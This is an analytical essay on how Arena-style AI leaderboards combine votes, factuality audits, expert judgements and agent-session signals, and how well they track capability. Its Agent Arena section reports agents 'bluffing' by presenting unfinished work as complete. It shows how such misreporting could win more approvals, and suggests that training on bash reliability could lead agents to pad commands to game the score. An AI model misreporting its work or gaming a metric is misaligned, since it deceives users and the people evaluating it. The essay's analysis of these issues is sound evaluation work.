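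### Combining votes and facts in one score

Arena uses the audit to offer an alternative ranking. It fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and the fact comparisons together, by minimising

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the fact comparisons)

Here w is the factuality weight, which Arena sets at 25%. Raising it from 0% to 100% moves the scores from depending only on votes to depending only on facts. The full formula also includes a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme.

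A vote usually has a winner, but a fact comparison produces a number between 0 and 1:

result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(average for A − average for B) / T))

The constant T determines how much a gap in accuracy matters. Suppose A's claims average 0.9 and B's 0.8. A would get a result of 0.52, almost a tie, if T were 1, and 0.73 if T were 0.1. Arena chooses T so that the fact results vary as much as the votes do, because otherwise the fact results would have little influence at any weight.

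Suppose two models, A and B, are compared, and A wins 55% of the votes but only 45% of the fact comparisons. If Arena averages each part of the formula over that part's own battles, the best-fitting win rate for A is the weighted average of the two percentages. With a 25% weight on the fact comparisons, this is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 45% = 52.5%.

| Factuality weight | A's combined win rate | A's lead in points |
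|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 35 |
| 25% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 45% | −35 |

The default weight therefore halves A's lead but leaves A in first place. Arena says that a model that is not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" at this weight. The arithmetic supports this when the race is close. A model that leads the runner-up by 7 points wins about 51% of votes against it, and would lose its lead if it won fewer than 47% of the fact comparisons. But a model that wins 55% of votes against the runner-up keeps its lead unless it wins fewer than 35% of the fact comparisons, so a popular model can be clearly less accurate than its rival and still come first.

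Arena also needs a rule for answers that make no checkable claims. If only one of the two answers makes any, the comparison is a tie when those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither makes any, only the vote counts. An answer without checkable claims therefore can't lose a fact comparison, which protects poems, jokes and most refusals. Arena relies on the votes to penalise models that avoid errors by making no claims.

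According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), visitors have to switch on the combined score in a menu and can't change the weight. Arena listed no change to this default in its changelog up to 26 October 2026, so people who quote the default ranking are quoting votes without any check on facts.

### How far to trust the audit

The AI agents that do the checking also make mistakes. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, which is plausible if the people are voters who don't check. But its announcement gives no error rate for the agents. Arena also reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. An agent has less opportunity for such favouritism when it checks a single claim against web pages than when it chooses between whole answers. Still, a checker could make the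 same factual error as a model from the same company, and the audit would then count the error as a fact.

The audit also covers only some of the ways an answer can be wrong. It doesn't test whether code runs, whether a summary leaves out the main point, or whether a model's claim to have run tests is true. The answer about the circuit breaker could score very well, because each of its claims is correct even though the advice is dangerous.

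Because the score is an average, an answer with two false claims out of twenty scores 90% and beats one with a single false claim out of five, which scores 80%, even though it has twice as many errors. Averaging also counts a wrong dose the same as a wrong publication date. Arena calls its own checking "very pedantic" and cites this as a reason to keep the weight well below 100%. It adds that people would usually rather have a lot of information that is 90% true than very little that is 100% true.

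Longer answers contain more claims to check. Arena averages over the claims, so extra ones don't automatically lower an answer's score. But a model that adds detail often moves from well-known facts to obscure ones, which it is more likely to get wrong. Longer answers could therefore win more votes but score lower on accuracy, weakening the correlation between the two, unless style control has removed voters' preference for length.

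A narrow range of accuracy could weaken the correlation further. Suppose one model gets 89% of its claims right and another gets 85%. If each answer contains five claims, the second model makes about one extra false claim in every five answers. In most battles between them, even a voter who caught every error would have to decide on other grounds. The correlation across models could therefore be weak even if voters care about truth and notice errors.

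A more direct test would be to count how often an answer won its battle when it was clearly more accurate than the other. Arena has both the votes and the fact checks for these battles, but in its announcement it compares only the models' overall scores. Until somebody publishes that count, the audit is good evidence that the ranking doesn't measure factual accuracy, but much weaker evidence about how voters respond to false claims.

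### Citations that win votes without supporting the claim

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked more closely at individual answers. Their data come from the first seven weeks of Arena's search leaderboard, from March to May 2025, and consist of 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. These models cite web pages for their claims, so a voter can in principle click a link to check a claim.

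The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, as style control does. Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model read the cited pages and decide whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If the features are scaled in the usual way, either kind adds nearly 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of battles between equally strong models. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

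An irrelevant citation thus attracted almost as many votes as a supporting one. Miroyan and colleagues note that this is a correlation. The obvious explanation is that voters take a link as a sign of reliability without opening it, but models that search more widely may also both give better answers and pick up more stray links. An experiment that showed voters the same answer with good links, irrelevant links and no links would test whether the links themselves win votes.

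Researchers appear to be harder to impress. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature, and its first voters were 102 researchers.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues later analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in citations grew by one standard deviation. Its chance rose by 1.8 points when its citations came from a wider variety of sources. Longer answers had no significant advantage.

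Extra citations won votes on Search Arena but lost them on SciArena, perhaps because SciArena's voters are researchers who know the field and can recognise a paper that has nothing to do with the claim. SciArena also differed in giving both models the same retrieved papers and removing headings, bold type and lists, so voters had less formatting to judge by. Hou and colleagues counted the citations without checking whether they supported the claims, so the researchers may have preferred fewer references without examining them more closely than Arena's voters do.

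### When experts grade the same battles

Several teams have asked experts to judge battles that ordinary users had already voted on. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the 2024 paper by Arena's founders showed that Arena's votes agree with expert judgement. But models were much weaker then, and their mistakes may have been easier to spot.

More recent checks give varied results. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), a site where users compare working programs, two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 sessions and voted without seeing the original votes. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), users and experts compared animations of dots meant to look like a living creature. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts re-judge 100 Search Arena battles, leaving out ties. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them.

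| Votes re-graded | Battles | Experts agreed with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (animations) | 150 | 84.3% to 88.7% |
| *BigCodeArena* (programs) | 470 | 80.4% and 86.0% |
| Miroyan and colleagues (web search) | 100 | 68% |
| Surge AI (Arena leaderboard) | 500 | 48% |

Crowd voters agree with experts most often when they can see the result, such as a moving figure or a running program. The two expert programmers agreed with each other only 83.2% of the time, so the crowd agreed with them about as often as another expert would have. Agreement is lower for web searches, where voters have to read sources to find errors. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the person who typed the question knows what they wanted.

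Surge AI's figure is hard to interpret. If its graders had to choose between A and B, the voters agreed with them about as often as a coin toss would, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If ties counted as a separate verdict, 48% agreement reflects less badly on the voters. Surge doesn't say who the graders were, how it selected the votes or how it treated ties. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of paid human evaluation it recommends in place of open voting. Its two published examples show that voters sometimes choose a false answer, but not how often.

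Surge also claims, without giving any measurements, that voters skim for two seconds and then click. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports measurements from another voting site with the same format, which ran for four days at a conference on language models and online. The organisers discarded votes cast too fast for the voter to have read both answers, and all votes from browsers that mostly failed this test. This removed nearly a quarter of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. The organisers also included battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Most of these voters were evidently paying attention, but an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a wrong date, and conference visitors probably know more about language models than Arena's voters do.

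Disagreement over individual answers does not always change a ranking. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowd workers with screened experts on answers from six models, and finds that the two groups disagreed on 23.6% of the comparisons it analysed. With so few models, the disagreement didn't show up in the ranking. Two experts rating the same pair of answers also disagreed with each other about half the time.

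The effect of wrong votes on a ranking depends on whether they favour one model. Suppose model A gives the better answer in 60% of its battles with model B, and voters get 20% of all battles wrong. If the mistakes are random, A wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of the votes, and its lead shrinks from about 70 rating points to 42. If all the mistakes favour B, perhaps because B sounds more confident or adds more links, A wins only 40% and B ranks above it. Collecting more votes averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove one-sided ones, and the Search Arena results suggest that at least some mistakes are one-sided.

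## How far the ranking agrees with tests of capability

A ranking can be accurate despite many bad votes if the better models still win more often. The natural check on Arena is therefore to compare its ranking with the ranking of the same models on tests that have correct answers. Researchers usually report the agreement as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation with Arena is often high across a wide range of models. It tends to be weaker among the leading models, but the samples are too small to show how weak it is.

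### Why agreement fades near the top

*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models judged matches between other models. The researchers scored each judge on how consistent its choices were and compared this score with the judge's own Arena score. The correlation was 0.91 across all the judges. The judges fell into three clusters, with correlations of 0.74 within the weakest, 0.76 within the middle one and only 0.12 within the strongest. Exam results can show the same pattern, although consistency is not itself an exam.

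General progress in language models makes almost any two measures of them agree across the whole list. In the same way, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children are taller and know more words, but the correlation almost disappears within a single class.

The second reason applies even when votes really do depend on capability. If a researcher keeps only the top models, the differences in capability between them shrink, while the other influences on votes stay as large as before. If r is the correlation across all models, and the selected models have u times the original spread in capability, the standard formula gives

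correlation among the selected models = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.9 across all models and the leaders' scores have a fifth of the full spread, the correlation among the leaders is 0.18 / √(0.19 + 0.0324), or about 0.38. A fifth is plausible, because the top thirty models spanned about 60 Arena points in November 2025, while a short list of good-value models that Arena published later runs from 1,506 to 1,274. Many old models score lower still. A weak correlation among the leaders therefore doesn't prove that voters have stopped noticing capability.

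*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-judged rankings of 22 fairly recent models with the Arena ranking. The models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, answered 500 hard technical questions and 250 creative writing prompts. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, and the researchers repeated this with each of the 22 models as the opponent. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau against the Arena ranking averaged 0.48, meaning about 74% of pairs were in the same order. It varied from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the opponent.

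The shortcut of using a single opponent can't explain most of the gap, because the same rankings agreed with the judge's own full set of comparisons at 0.90. The judge and the public seem to use somewhat different criteria for a good answer. Since the judge relied on its own criteria and had no answer key, the result doesn't show whether the judge or the public was better at recognising capability.

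Agreement also depends on how closely a test resembles what the voters do. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares test scores with the ranking from a separate arena in Basque. Average scores on Basque tests correlated with that ranking at above 0.80. The correlation for English tests was positive but not distinguishable from chance, and Spanish tests showed none on average. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares a test of multi-turn conversation in European languages with other rankings of the same five models. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.60 with LMArena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0 with BrowseComp, which tests web research. With only five models, each drop in that series amounts to one of ten pairs changing order. The pattern is plausible, since a conversation test should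 resemble chat votes more than an exam does, but five models are too small a sample to support it alone.

*Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) found a moderate correlation between scores on multiple-choice medical tests and Arena scores, and a stronger one among larger models. The researchers suspect that larger models write more coherent answers, which voters like. If so, part of the correlation comes from writing quality and would remain even if voters could not judge the medical content.

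### Which skills go with votes

An average over many tests can hide the fact that votes follow some abilities and ignore others. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tried to separate them. They gave 44 tests to 60 models and applied factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to find the common abilities behind test scores. It describes each result as

score on a test = loading₁ × skill₁ + … + loading₈ × skill₈ + remainder

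A skill here is a number for each model, and a loading measures how much a test draws on that skill. The program estimates both from the pattern of scores. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably share a skill. Eight skills were enough to reproduce most of the table of results. Researchers call such a table "low-rank". AI models then suggested a name for each skill based on the tests that drew on it most.

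Thirteen of the 60 models also had Arena scores. Across those 13, the skills correlated with the Arena ranking as follows:

| Skill | Examples of tests | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | paraphrases, film reviews | 0.70 |
| Specialist knowledge | medical and legal questions | 0.65 |
| Long documents | reading, summarising | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgement | toxic comments | 0.39 |
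| Graduate-level reasoning | physics, law | 0.29 |
| Following instructions | truthful open-ended answers | 0.25 |
| Precision and fidelity | arithmetic, faithful summaries | 0.12 |
| Entailment and bias | whether one sentence follows from another, social bias | −0.81 |

Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters reward broad comprehension and confident recall, give too little credit for precision and deep reasoning, and penalise the kind of cautious answers that avoid bias. This fits what is known about plausible errors, but the sample supports only part of their conclusion. With 13 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance, and only those for comprehension, recall and avoiding bias do. The order of the correlations for precision (0.12) and long documents (0.42) could easily reverse in another sample.

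The average of the eight skills correlated with Arena at 0.73. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.91, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak to a very strong correlation. Maimon and colleagues found that the figure stays near 0.72 when they leave out one model at a time, but this cannot show what a different set of 13 models would have given. The result also depends on the method. A similar technique that doesn't separate shared from test-specific variation gave 0.28, while a plain average of all the test scores, which doesn't use the skills, gave 0.86.

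One test, in which a model combines facts from two Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97. Picking the best of 44 tests after seeing the results overstates the agreement, though a figure that high is unlikely to be pure luck.

The negative correlation for entailment and bias is large enough to take seriously as a fact about these models, but the reason for it is less certain. Perhaps voters dislike guarded, formal answers, as Maimon and colleagues suppose. But the entailment tests call for a bare label, and the researchers included further models if at least half of their answers were valid. A chatty model could lose points for putting the right label inside a paragraph, even if voters preferred its longer answers. Oddly, MMLU, a well-known exam in 57 subjects, had almost no correlation with Arena in this sample, although specialist medical questions had a strong one. That difference looks more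 like a quirk of the 13 models and the test formats than evidence about what voters value.

### Ten leading models compared

Comparing recent leading models requires a broad measure of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates from the results of many benchmarks. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, published on 5 November 2025, includes two lists of thirty leading models. Ten models on both lists also have an ECI value in Epoch's table.

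LMArena weighted the votes in the "balanced" list so that eight occupational fields, such as software and medicine, counted equally. The "expert" list uses only the most demanding prompts. Places in brackets are each model's position among these ten.

| Model and Arena setting | Balanced score | Expert score | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,450 (1) | 1,465 (3) | 146.2 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 1,445 (2) | 1,484 (2) | 144.3 (6) |
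| o3 | 1,441 (3) | 1,444 (5) | 147.1 (2=) |
| GPT-5, high | 1,440 (4) | 1,461 (4) | 150.0 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 1,439 (5) | 1,501 (1) | 146.9 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,436 (6) | 1,430 (8=) | 140.3 (10) |
| Qwen3-Max, September version | 1,417 (7=) | 1,424 (10) | 144.2 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 1,417 (7=) | 1,443 (6) | 143.1 (8) |
| Grok 4 | 1,414 (9) | 1,434 (7) | 147.1 (2=) |
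| GLM-4.6 | 1,412 (10) | 1,430 (8=) | 141.0 (9) |

The rank correlation between the balanced score and the ECI is 0.38, with a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.81. Grok 4, which ties for second on the tests but ranks ninth with voters, accounts for much of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.63. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rank four places higher with voters than on the tests.

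Imprecise measurements lower the correlation further. Epoch gives each ECI value a range, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the only pair among the ten models whose ranges don't overlap. The Arena scores are more precise, but only 14 points separate first place from sixth.

The two measures also treat reasoning differently. LMArena ranks the "thinking" versions of Claude separately from the ordinary ones, and the table uses whichever version placed higher. The thinking versions could spend up to 16,000 tokens on reasoning for the two Opus models and 32,000 for Sonnet. LMArena ran GPT-5 at high effort and o3 at its normal setting. Epoch assigns each model one ECI value whatever the setting, so GPT-5 has 150.0 at both medium and high effort. Voters may therefore judge a quick version of a model while its ECI value reflects a slower one.

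That may matter for newer OpenAI models. In the October 2026 ranking that IT之家 recorded, GPT-5.5 had just entered the text board in 29th place with 1,477 points, and no reasoning setting appears beside its name. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort was third with 1,504. Epoch ranks GPT-5.5 higher, at 158.6 to Opus 4.6's 155.6. Only three other models appear in both tables: Opus 4.7, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rank correlation between the tables is 0.46, but five models are too few for that to mean much.

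More reasoning probably wouldn't lift GPT-5.5 to the top, judging by the Claude models. Opus 4.6 gained only 6 points from its high setting on the same board, and Opus 4.7 gained 7.

The disagreement is more striking for GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch's index in September 2026 but was outside Arena's text top ten in the week to 11 October. It did come second on Arena's board for front-end web development. On 22 November, Arena's text top ten included no OpenAI models.

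### Harder prompts from the same public

If everyday questions are too easy to separate the leading models, harder ones might bring the votes closer to the tests, and early evidence pointed that way. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) showed that Meta's Llama 3 70B won around 60% of battles against the top models of the time on open-ended creative requests, such as writing the first chapter of a novel, but did less well on closed reasoning questions. Llama 3's overall score combined results from both kinds of question.

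Arena has since added several filters. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the first in May 2024. A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria, which include specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. For the expert category, LMArena uses DeepSeek-V3 to classify whether a prompt, without the answers, looks like a question from someone at the forefront of a field. Most prompts that pass this filter are also hard, but some are non-technical, such as a request to analyse the miscommunication behind a railway incident.

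Models' scores spread out as the prompts become harder. A smaller set of votes can spread the scores by chance alone, so LMArena compared samples with equal numbers of votes. The top thirty models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard ones and 84 on expert ones. At those spreads, the first model should beat the thirtieth in 58% of battles across all prompts and 62% of battles on expert ones. The wider spread means that votes on harder prompts favour some models more clearly, but those models aren't necessarily more capable.

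The order of the models also changes on expert prompts. A version of GPT-4o ranked seventh on the balanced list but outside the top thirty on the expert list. Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, from December 2025, compares general and expert scores for 139 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored nearly the same on general prompts, with 1,460 and 1,465 points. On expert prompts Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440, a gap that means Opus should win 65% of their matchups.

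Harder prompts generally favour models that reason before answering. On expert prompts, these models gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost 9. However, the biggest gain was 85 points, for Opus 4.5 without thinking, compared with about 52 for its thinking version.

The expert ranking also agrees a little better with Epoch's index than the balanced ranking does. For the ten models in the table, the correlations are 0.51 and 0.38 respectively. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is far too small to trust with ten models.

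LMArena compared its own ranking with GDPval, OpenAI's curated set of professional tasks, and found "strong alignment". Five models appear in both rankings. The rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs if OpenAI tested the thinking version of Opus 4.1, and seven if it tested the ordinary version. LMArena says it doesn't know which version OpenAI used.

People who vote on harder prompts aren't necessarily experts. One of LMArena's examples of a prompt in its expert category asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria exist. That prompt could come from a mathematician testing a model, or from a student who has never understood the theorem and would have to choose between two proofs without being able to follow either. LMArena describes the category as containing prompts "from expert users", but it checks nothing about the users,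 so the category shows which models the public prefers on difficult questions.

The occupational categories have the same weakness. LMArena adapted 23 fields from the US government's list of occupations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to any number of them. In November 2025, Claude models led in software and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro led in writing and science, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did well in medicine. These boards are useful for comparing models on a topic, but they count a tenant's question about a lease under law just as they count a solicitor's.

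The difference between topic and profession seems to matter. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 100,000 battles from a rival ranking run by Scale AI, which knows more about its voters than Arena does. According to Scale Labs, the researchers sorted users into 12 professions by the most recent job title on their résumés. They found that profession, and not just topic, strongly affects which models people prefer. If that holds for Arena's users, labelling prompts by topic can't replace knowing who is voting.

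### Voters who know the field

Some arenas, such as SciArena, select their voters instead. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also matched each voter to the subject. They recruited 105 people who had written AI papers, asked about their research areas and publications, and gave them pairs of anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. The voters judged each pair on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness, and had to give written reasons. The instructions warned them against rewarding fluent prose or a long list of citations.

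The results look very different from a public leaderboard. Human-written reviews ranked first on all five points, and the AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive battles against them, or 23%. On overall usefulness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,136, Grok 4 scored 799 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 400. If the scale works like Arena's, Grok should beat Gemini about 91% of the time. On the balanced list of November 2025, however, Gemini led Grok by 36 points, which implies Gemini should win 55% of the time.

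The public may not have been wrong about Gemini, because the two groups of voters judged different tasks. Few people on Arena ask for literature reviews. Grok also used nearly twice as many tokens per review as Gemini, which may have helped it cover more papers. Only an experiment in which both groups vote on the same pairs could separate the effect of the voters from the effect of the task.

Specialist voting is also expensive, so arenas that rely on it are small. Zhao, Chen and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgements on ten systems. An arena of this size can provide a good deal of evidence about a few systems on one kind of work, but it couldn't rank every new release each week.

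### When votes and tests disagree

When a model does well on tests but badly with voters, as Grok 4 did, the votes may not reflect something the model can do, or the tests may leave out something users want.

The case for the first reading is strongest when most prompts are easy. Suppose model A can solve 5% of prompts that defeat model B and wins all of those battles, and the two models split the other 95% evenly. A then wins 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5% of the votes and leads by about 17 rating points. If B is slightly more pleasant to read and wins 53% of the easy battles, A's total falls to 49.7% and B ranks first, even though nobody has voted foolishly. A's extra ability is real, but users need it so rarely that a small difference in style outweighs it. B may well be the right choice for someone who wants help with everyday email, but a chemist whose work falls in the other 5% would do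 badly by following the ranking.

Defenders of the second reading point out that benchmarks favour whatever is easy to mark. About a quarter of Arena's prompts in November 2025 concerned writing, literature and language, where an answer key is seldom possible. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk based on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores conceal weaknesses in judgement. Models still struggle to reject questions with false premises, satisfy expert users and produce work whose quality is hard to specify.

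The types of prompt on which a model loses votes can help to choose between the readings. GPT-4o was only 4 points behind GPT-5 on the balanced list, but it fell further behind on expert prompts and came last of the shared models on GDPval. Its general score probably reflects qualities that matter more in conversation than in skilled work. Grok 4 is harder to explain because it ranked lower than its test results would suggest on expert prompts as well as on the balanced list, so easy questions can't be the whole reason. Its developers may have prepared it especially well for benchmark-style problems, or voters may have disliked something about its answers other than their accuracy.

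## Whether a chat ranking predicts usefulness in long tasks and agent work

People increasingly give models whole tasks. A shop owner might ask an agent to turn two years of sales files into a report. The agent opens the files, writes and runs a small program, fixes whatever fails and saves a report with charts. If the program leaves out refunds, the charts will look just as good, and the owner may not learn of the error until an accountant finds it.

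A chat vote contains little information about long tasks and agent work, because the report's quality depends on dozens of steps that the owner never sees.

### What a vote on one answer misses

Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.5%. In single answers, the first model makes one extra mistake in every 200, which hardly any voter would notice. Over 100 steps, the first model finishes without a mistake 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the second 61%. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so fewer runs fail than these figures imply, but chat battles rarely test the skill of repairing mistakes.

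Cost also matters much more in agent work than in chat. On 22 November 2026, the median task on the Text Arena cost $0.24 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.05 with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Arena, and few people would choose a model to save 19 cents. For coding tasks on the same day, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) lists $33.11 for Fable and $2.17 for Carbon. The median coding task took an hour with Fable and 17 minutes with Carbon.

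The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. In the July talk *Closing Keynote*, Chiang (2026) said Claude Sonnet 5 used more than 200,000 output tokens per task, compared with perhaps a few thousand for a ChatGPT question a couple of years earlier. Some models with low list prices are expensive to use because they take more steps, or because users need more rounds to get what they want.

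### Random assignment instead of battles

On 4 June 2026, Arena opened Agent Arena, a separate ranking for long tasks and agent work. Each user works with one agent, sometimes over hundreds of turns, instead of comparing two in a battle, and Arena (2026) compares the results across users.

When someone starts a session, Arena picks the main model at random. This model, the orchestrator, decides which tools to call, and it normally stays the same throughout the session. Arena doesn't reveal its name, even after the user has given feedback. Arena then extracts several outcomes from the record of the session, such as whether the user approved the result. For each outcome it calculates:

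effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

Suppose users approve 70% of tasks with model A, 60% with B and 50% with C. The average is 60%, so A's effect is +10 points, B's is 0 and C's is −10. If A handled 80% of the sessions and the others 10% each, the plain average over sessions would be 67%, and A would seem to add only 3 points. Arena therefore weights the sessions so that each model counts equally in the baseline. It also gives recent sessions more weight, and averages a model's effects on all outcomes into one figure called "net improvement".

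Random assignment makes success rates easier to compare across models. If users chose their own models, people with the hardest problems might choose the strongest one, which would then fail more often than a weak model given easy requests. Random assignment gives each model roughly the same mix of users and tasks, so a lasting difference in outcomes should come from the model.

The method needs a lot of data because nobody sees two models attempt the same task. If about 60% of tasks succeed, detecting a difference of one percentage point between two models takes around 18,000 rated tasks for each. On 13 August, Arena (2026) ranked 49 models on 1,793,983 sessions, or about 37,000 per model on average. The top three, two versions of Claude Opus 5 and one of Claude Fable 5, were within 0.24 points of each other, which is probably too close to tell them apart.

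The randomisation also has a small flaw. Arena (2026) explains on its help page that if a response is likely to fail and break the session, its system may switch to another model so that the user can continue. Arena doesn't say there how the ranking treats these sessions. If the first model were credited with its replacement's result, models prone to such failures would look better than they are.

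Net improvement, like an Arena score, is relative to the other models on the board. When a strong model joins, the average rises and every other model's figure falls. Claude Opus 5 led in August with +12.19%, and Arena lists Claude Opus 5.5 at +20.35% on a later version of the board. The two figures have different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

### What users think and what the computer reports

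Arena started with five signals, its name for the outcomes it extracts. Three depend on the user's reaction and two on what happened in the software environment where the agent worked. (Bash is a program that runs typed commands on a computer.)

| Signal in June 2026 | What Arena recorded | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | User's opinion |
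| Praise vs. complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumbered complaints | User's opinion |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction | User's opinion |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to get past its own error | Environment |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Environment |

According to the launch post, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research, 10.6% planning and 8.9% debugging. Agents wrote 40.3 million lines of code that week, and users downloaded files more than 50,000 times. The ranking therefore has a much firmer connection to real work than chat votes have. However, agents used no tools in about a quarter of the sessions, so part of the data may resemble ordinary chat.

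The users' three signals are opinions about finished work, such as a spreadsheet they have opened, so they are better informed than a vote on a single answer. But users can only react to faults they notice, and Arena found that agents sometimes hide faults.

Agents usually complete every part of a multi-part request, and when they fall short they typically leave one part unfinished. More rarely, an agent presents the work as complete when it could have pointed out the gap, which Arena calls "bluffing". Arena gives no rate for this in its launch post. In a Product Hunt comment, it said that agents are more likely to misreport completion when a task is complex, but it gave no data.

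A model can raise its score by presenting unfinished work as complete. Suppose model A finishes 70 out of 100 tasks and reports the other 30 as incomplete. Model B finishes 65 but presents all 100 as complete, and users notice half of the 35 unfinished tasks. If users approve whatever looks complete, A gets 70 approvals and B gets 82 or 83, so the less capable and less honest model wins. Arena now counts false claims of completion in its separate Alignment Index, but these counts don't affect the main ranking.

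Missing feedback may also distort the results. Users can press a button after every turn but don't have to, and tasks without a click are presumably left out of the confirmed-success signal. If users close the tab after a poor result but stay to approve a good one, every model's measured success rate will be too high. The ranking won't change if users do this equally with all models, but it could if one model's failures are more annoying than another's and drive more people away before they click.

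### What two revisions corrected

Arena has since redefined two of the signals, and its explanations reveal how easily a sensible-looking measure can reward the wrong model.

The original steerability score measured how often a correction worked. Suppose model A needs correcting on 10 out of 100 tasks and fixes 5 of them, while model B needs correcting on 40 and fixes 28. B scores 70% and A scores 50%, even though B leaves 12 users with an unsolved problem and A leaves 5. A model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena noticed that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and that the score did not reflect this. Since 30 September it has judged every turn it can, so work that needs no correction counts in a model's favour, and repeated corrections count against it more than a single successful one.

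Bash recovery had the same flaw. It covered only sessions in which a command had failed, and measured how quickly the agent then ran one that worked. An agent that made a single hard-to-fix mistake in a week could score worse than one that kept mistyping commands and retyping them correctly.

Both scores also undid some of the benefit of random assignment. Even when two models receive the same mix of tasks, a strong model tends to fail only on the hardest ones, where a fix is difficult, while a weak model also fails on easy ones, where a second attempt usually works. A score based only on failures therefore compares the strong model's hardest sessions with a much easier set of sessions from the weak model. The simplest way to avoid this is to count every session, whether or not something went wrong.

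In October, Arena replaced its bash recovery metric with bash reliability, the share of commands that fail. It also replaced its rules for detecting failures with an AI judge, which looks at each command's purpose and outcome and decides whether the agent was at fault. The old rules had sometimes counted an empty search result as an error, and had missed real errors in chains of commands.

An agent can improve its score on the new measure by running pointless commands that succeed. If 2 of its 10 commands fail, its failure rate is 20%. If it makes the same 2 mistakes but runs 30 extra commands that succeed, the rate drops to 5%. Today's agents probably don't run extra commands to lower their failure rate, but training a model to improve this score might produce one that does. The measure also depends on the accuracy of an AI judge, as the factuality audit does.

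Many models changed rank when Arena introduced the new bash score, although the models were the same. Agent rankings from the summer therefore partly reflect the old score definitions.

### The index of November 2026

On 18 November Arena introduced the Agent Arena Index, which gives equal weight to four signals: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Arena dropped tool hallucination as a signal. Users' reactions now supply three of the four signals, or 75% of the weight, up from 60% in June. Arena's statement that its agent evaluation goes "far beyond human preference" is true of the range of behaviour it records, but not of the index's weighting.

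Coding, knowledge work and agentic chat have separate boards. The coding board, dated 22 November, covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5 in second place. The board has no explanation of its scale, so unlike Arena scores, these points can't be converted into a chance of winning.

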